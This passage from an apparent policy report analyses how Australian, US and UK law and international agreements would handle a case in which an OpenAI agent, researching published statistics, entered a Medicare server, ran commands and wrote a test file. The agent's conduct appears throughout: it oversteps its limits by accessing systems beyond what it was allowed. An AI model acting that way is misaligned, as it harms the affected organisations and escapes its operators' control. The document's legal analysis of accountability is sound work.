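The second part depends on which files the agent read. The other two are harder to prove, because the agent is not a legal person and the staff who set its task presumably expected it to read published statistics. In Bernardone (2026), *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for this kind of offence. Hattie expects prosecutors to find it very difficult to prove intention or knowledge when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

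The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raise much the same difficulty.

| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental element for unauthorised access | Intention to cause access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it | Intention to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised |
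| Where recklessness can be enough | Impairing data, after a knowingly unauthorised change | Causing damage, after intentional unauthorised access | Impairing a computer or data, through a knowingly unauthorised act |
| Whose fault can count as the company's | Directors and senior managers, or a corporate culture that tolerated the offence | An employee acting within their job, at least partly for the company's benefit | Traditionally, someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind" |
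| Link needed to prosecute | Conduct or its result in Australia | Includes foreign computers that affect US commerce or communications | The accused or the affected computer in the UK |

In all three countries, a person can be liable for recklessly causing damage after a break-in, but the break-in itself is generally an offence only if it was intentional. An operator who ran an agent knowing that it might enter other people's systems could therefore avoid liability for the break-in. The damage offences do not fit the Medicare case well either, because the agent wrote a test file but, according to OpenAI, deleted nothing.

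In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to gain access, and the law at the time did not also require him to intend the damage. Anyone who deliberately sends an agent into other people's systems is in a similar legal position. OpenAI's staff were not in that position, unless a prosecutor could show that they expected the agent to break in.

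Under Australia's rule on corporate culture, prosecutors could argue that OpenAI tolerated unauthorised access by letting poorly monitored agents use the internet. British and American prosecutors mostly lack this argument. But the rule can establish only the company's state of mind. An employee, officer or agent of the company must usually have committed the act itself, and "agent" here means someone with legal authority to act for another. A court would have to read the word very broadly to include software.

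By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended activity by its agents. A company that keeps running agents under the same conditions after that will find it harder than in June to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But current access offences require intention, and foreseeing a risk is usually not enough.

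#### The proposed offence

A "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the need to prove intention. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024, and the UK has them for bribery and fraud. Under the bribery laws, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. These offences still require a human being to commit the original crime.

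The review's version would go further. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed "engages in harmful conduct" and the company had not made a reasonable effort to stop it. The offence would not require intent by any person.

Much would depend on how parliament defined harm and reasonable steps. Reading internal settings might not count as harmful conduct if nobody suffered a loss. Disconnecting the computer from the internet, which Walsh argues OpenAI could simply have done, would have kept the agent from its task of researching published statistics online. A court might instead ask whether OpenAI could have limited the agent to reading public pages or had a monitor stop it when it began running commands on someone else's server.

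As worded, the recommendation covers only the model's developer, which creates two further problems. A company that builds its own agent on another firm's model and gives the agent a powerful credential may be better placed than the developer to prevent harm. Developers of open-weight models can't supervise their users at all. Parliament could address both problems by tying each company's duty to what it controls.

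### Evidence in another country

Australia probably has jurisdiction over the Medicare entry because the server and its data were in Australia. If all of the conduct took place abroad and the accused is a foreign company, prosecutors also need the Attorney-General's consent. Evidence is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Services Australia's logs may record what reached the server, but OpenAI holds the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the staff's messages about it.

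OpenAI has cooperated so far. It offered supporting evidence in its first email, and Kwon travelled from the United States to testify. If a company refused, Australian police could use mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one country gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The police would send their request through Australia's Attorney-General's Department to the US Department of Justice. American prosecutors could then ask a court to order the company to hand over the records. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A company might delete its logs in that time unless it had been ordered to keep them.

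Since January 2024, Australia and the United States have had a faster arrangement under a US law called the CLOUD Act, which lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American communications companies. It would be of little use here, because it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and unauthorised access to restricted data carries a maximum of two. Australia also may not use it to target American citizens or companies. The suspect here would be the service provider itself, and the agreement is designed for cases in which a provider holds a suspect's messages.

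Even a conviction might achieve little. Nobody can imprison a company, and Australia can most easily collect a fine if the company has money there. Walsh doubts that any fine would be large enough to matter to a firm as large as OpenAI. The threat of losing access to customers may put more pressure on companies. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026), the planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. The rapid review also recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. However, a government could also become reluctant to penalise a company whose investment it has sought.

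Quick notice also helps a government judge whether another state was responsible for an intrusion. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, points out that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation. He notes that nothing suggests the US government ordered the Medicare entry, and OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. International law generally makes a state responsible for a private company's actions only if the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. A government that finds an intruder cannot apply that test until it knows whose agent it was and what the operator had asked it to do. In June the stakes were low and nobody noticed. During a military crisis, an early message from the developer could keep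 a government from treating an accident as an attack.

### What could international agreements have changed?

Existing treaties mainly help police after a crime. The newer proposals are about disclosure, which was the main problem in the Medicare case.

| Route | Status | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | In force since 2004, with Australia, the US and the UK as members | Faster preservation of OpenAI's records if Australia had opened a criminal case |
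| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Adopted in December 2024, and needs 40 ratifications to take effect | Little, because the Budapest Convention already links the two countries |
| Existing incident-sharing networks | Mostly voluntary | A warning to the right officials on the day OpenAI decided to send one |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by the UK in November 2026 | Up to 26 days' earlier notice, if it led to a 72-hour deadline |

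The Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw illegal access to computers only when it is intentional. A company can be liable when poor supervision by its leaders makes a crime possible. This seems close to the Medicare case, but the rule applies only if a natural person acting under the company's authority commits the crime for its benefit. The convention's practical tools for cooperation between countries are more useful. Each member must have a contact point that answers at any hour, and one country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request.

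The UN convention covers similar offences and is open to every country, so it could help where a victim or developer is in a country outside the Budapest system. The UK and Australia signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that governments could use its broad rules on sharing evidence against journalists and security researchers. If a company's agent breaks into a foreign victim's systems, neither convention requires the company to tell the victim.

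National incident response teams already use networks such as FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams, to warn one another about attacks. If OpenAI had contacted the Australian Signals Directorate directly or through such a network, specialists could have begun work on 10 September instead of 15 September. But a contact list would not have made OpenAI write any sooner. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they mainly warn other developers under that agreement, not the organisations their agents have entered.

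Reporting is harder when one company's agents affect organisations in many countries. Each of OpenAI's more than 100 notices could have had a different deadline, form and definition of an incident. A common form would reduce the work. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a shared framework for AI incident reports. Australia is also working with other countries on common standards for reporting safety incidents, according to the rapid review's terms of reference, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

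The UK wants to take this further when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office proposed a Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, as well as Australia. G20 agreements are usually not legally binding, so each member would still have to write any deadline into its own rules.

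A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by 15 August. No reporting rule would have shortened the 54 days before that, when the evidence was in OpenAI's records but apparently nobody had looked at it.
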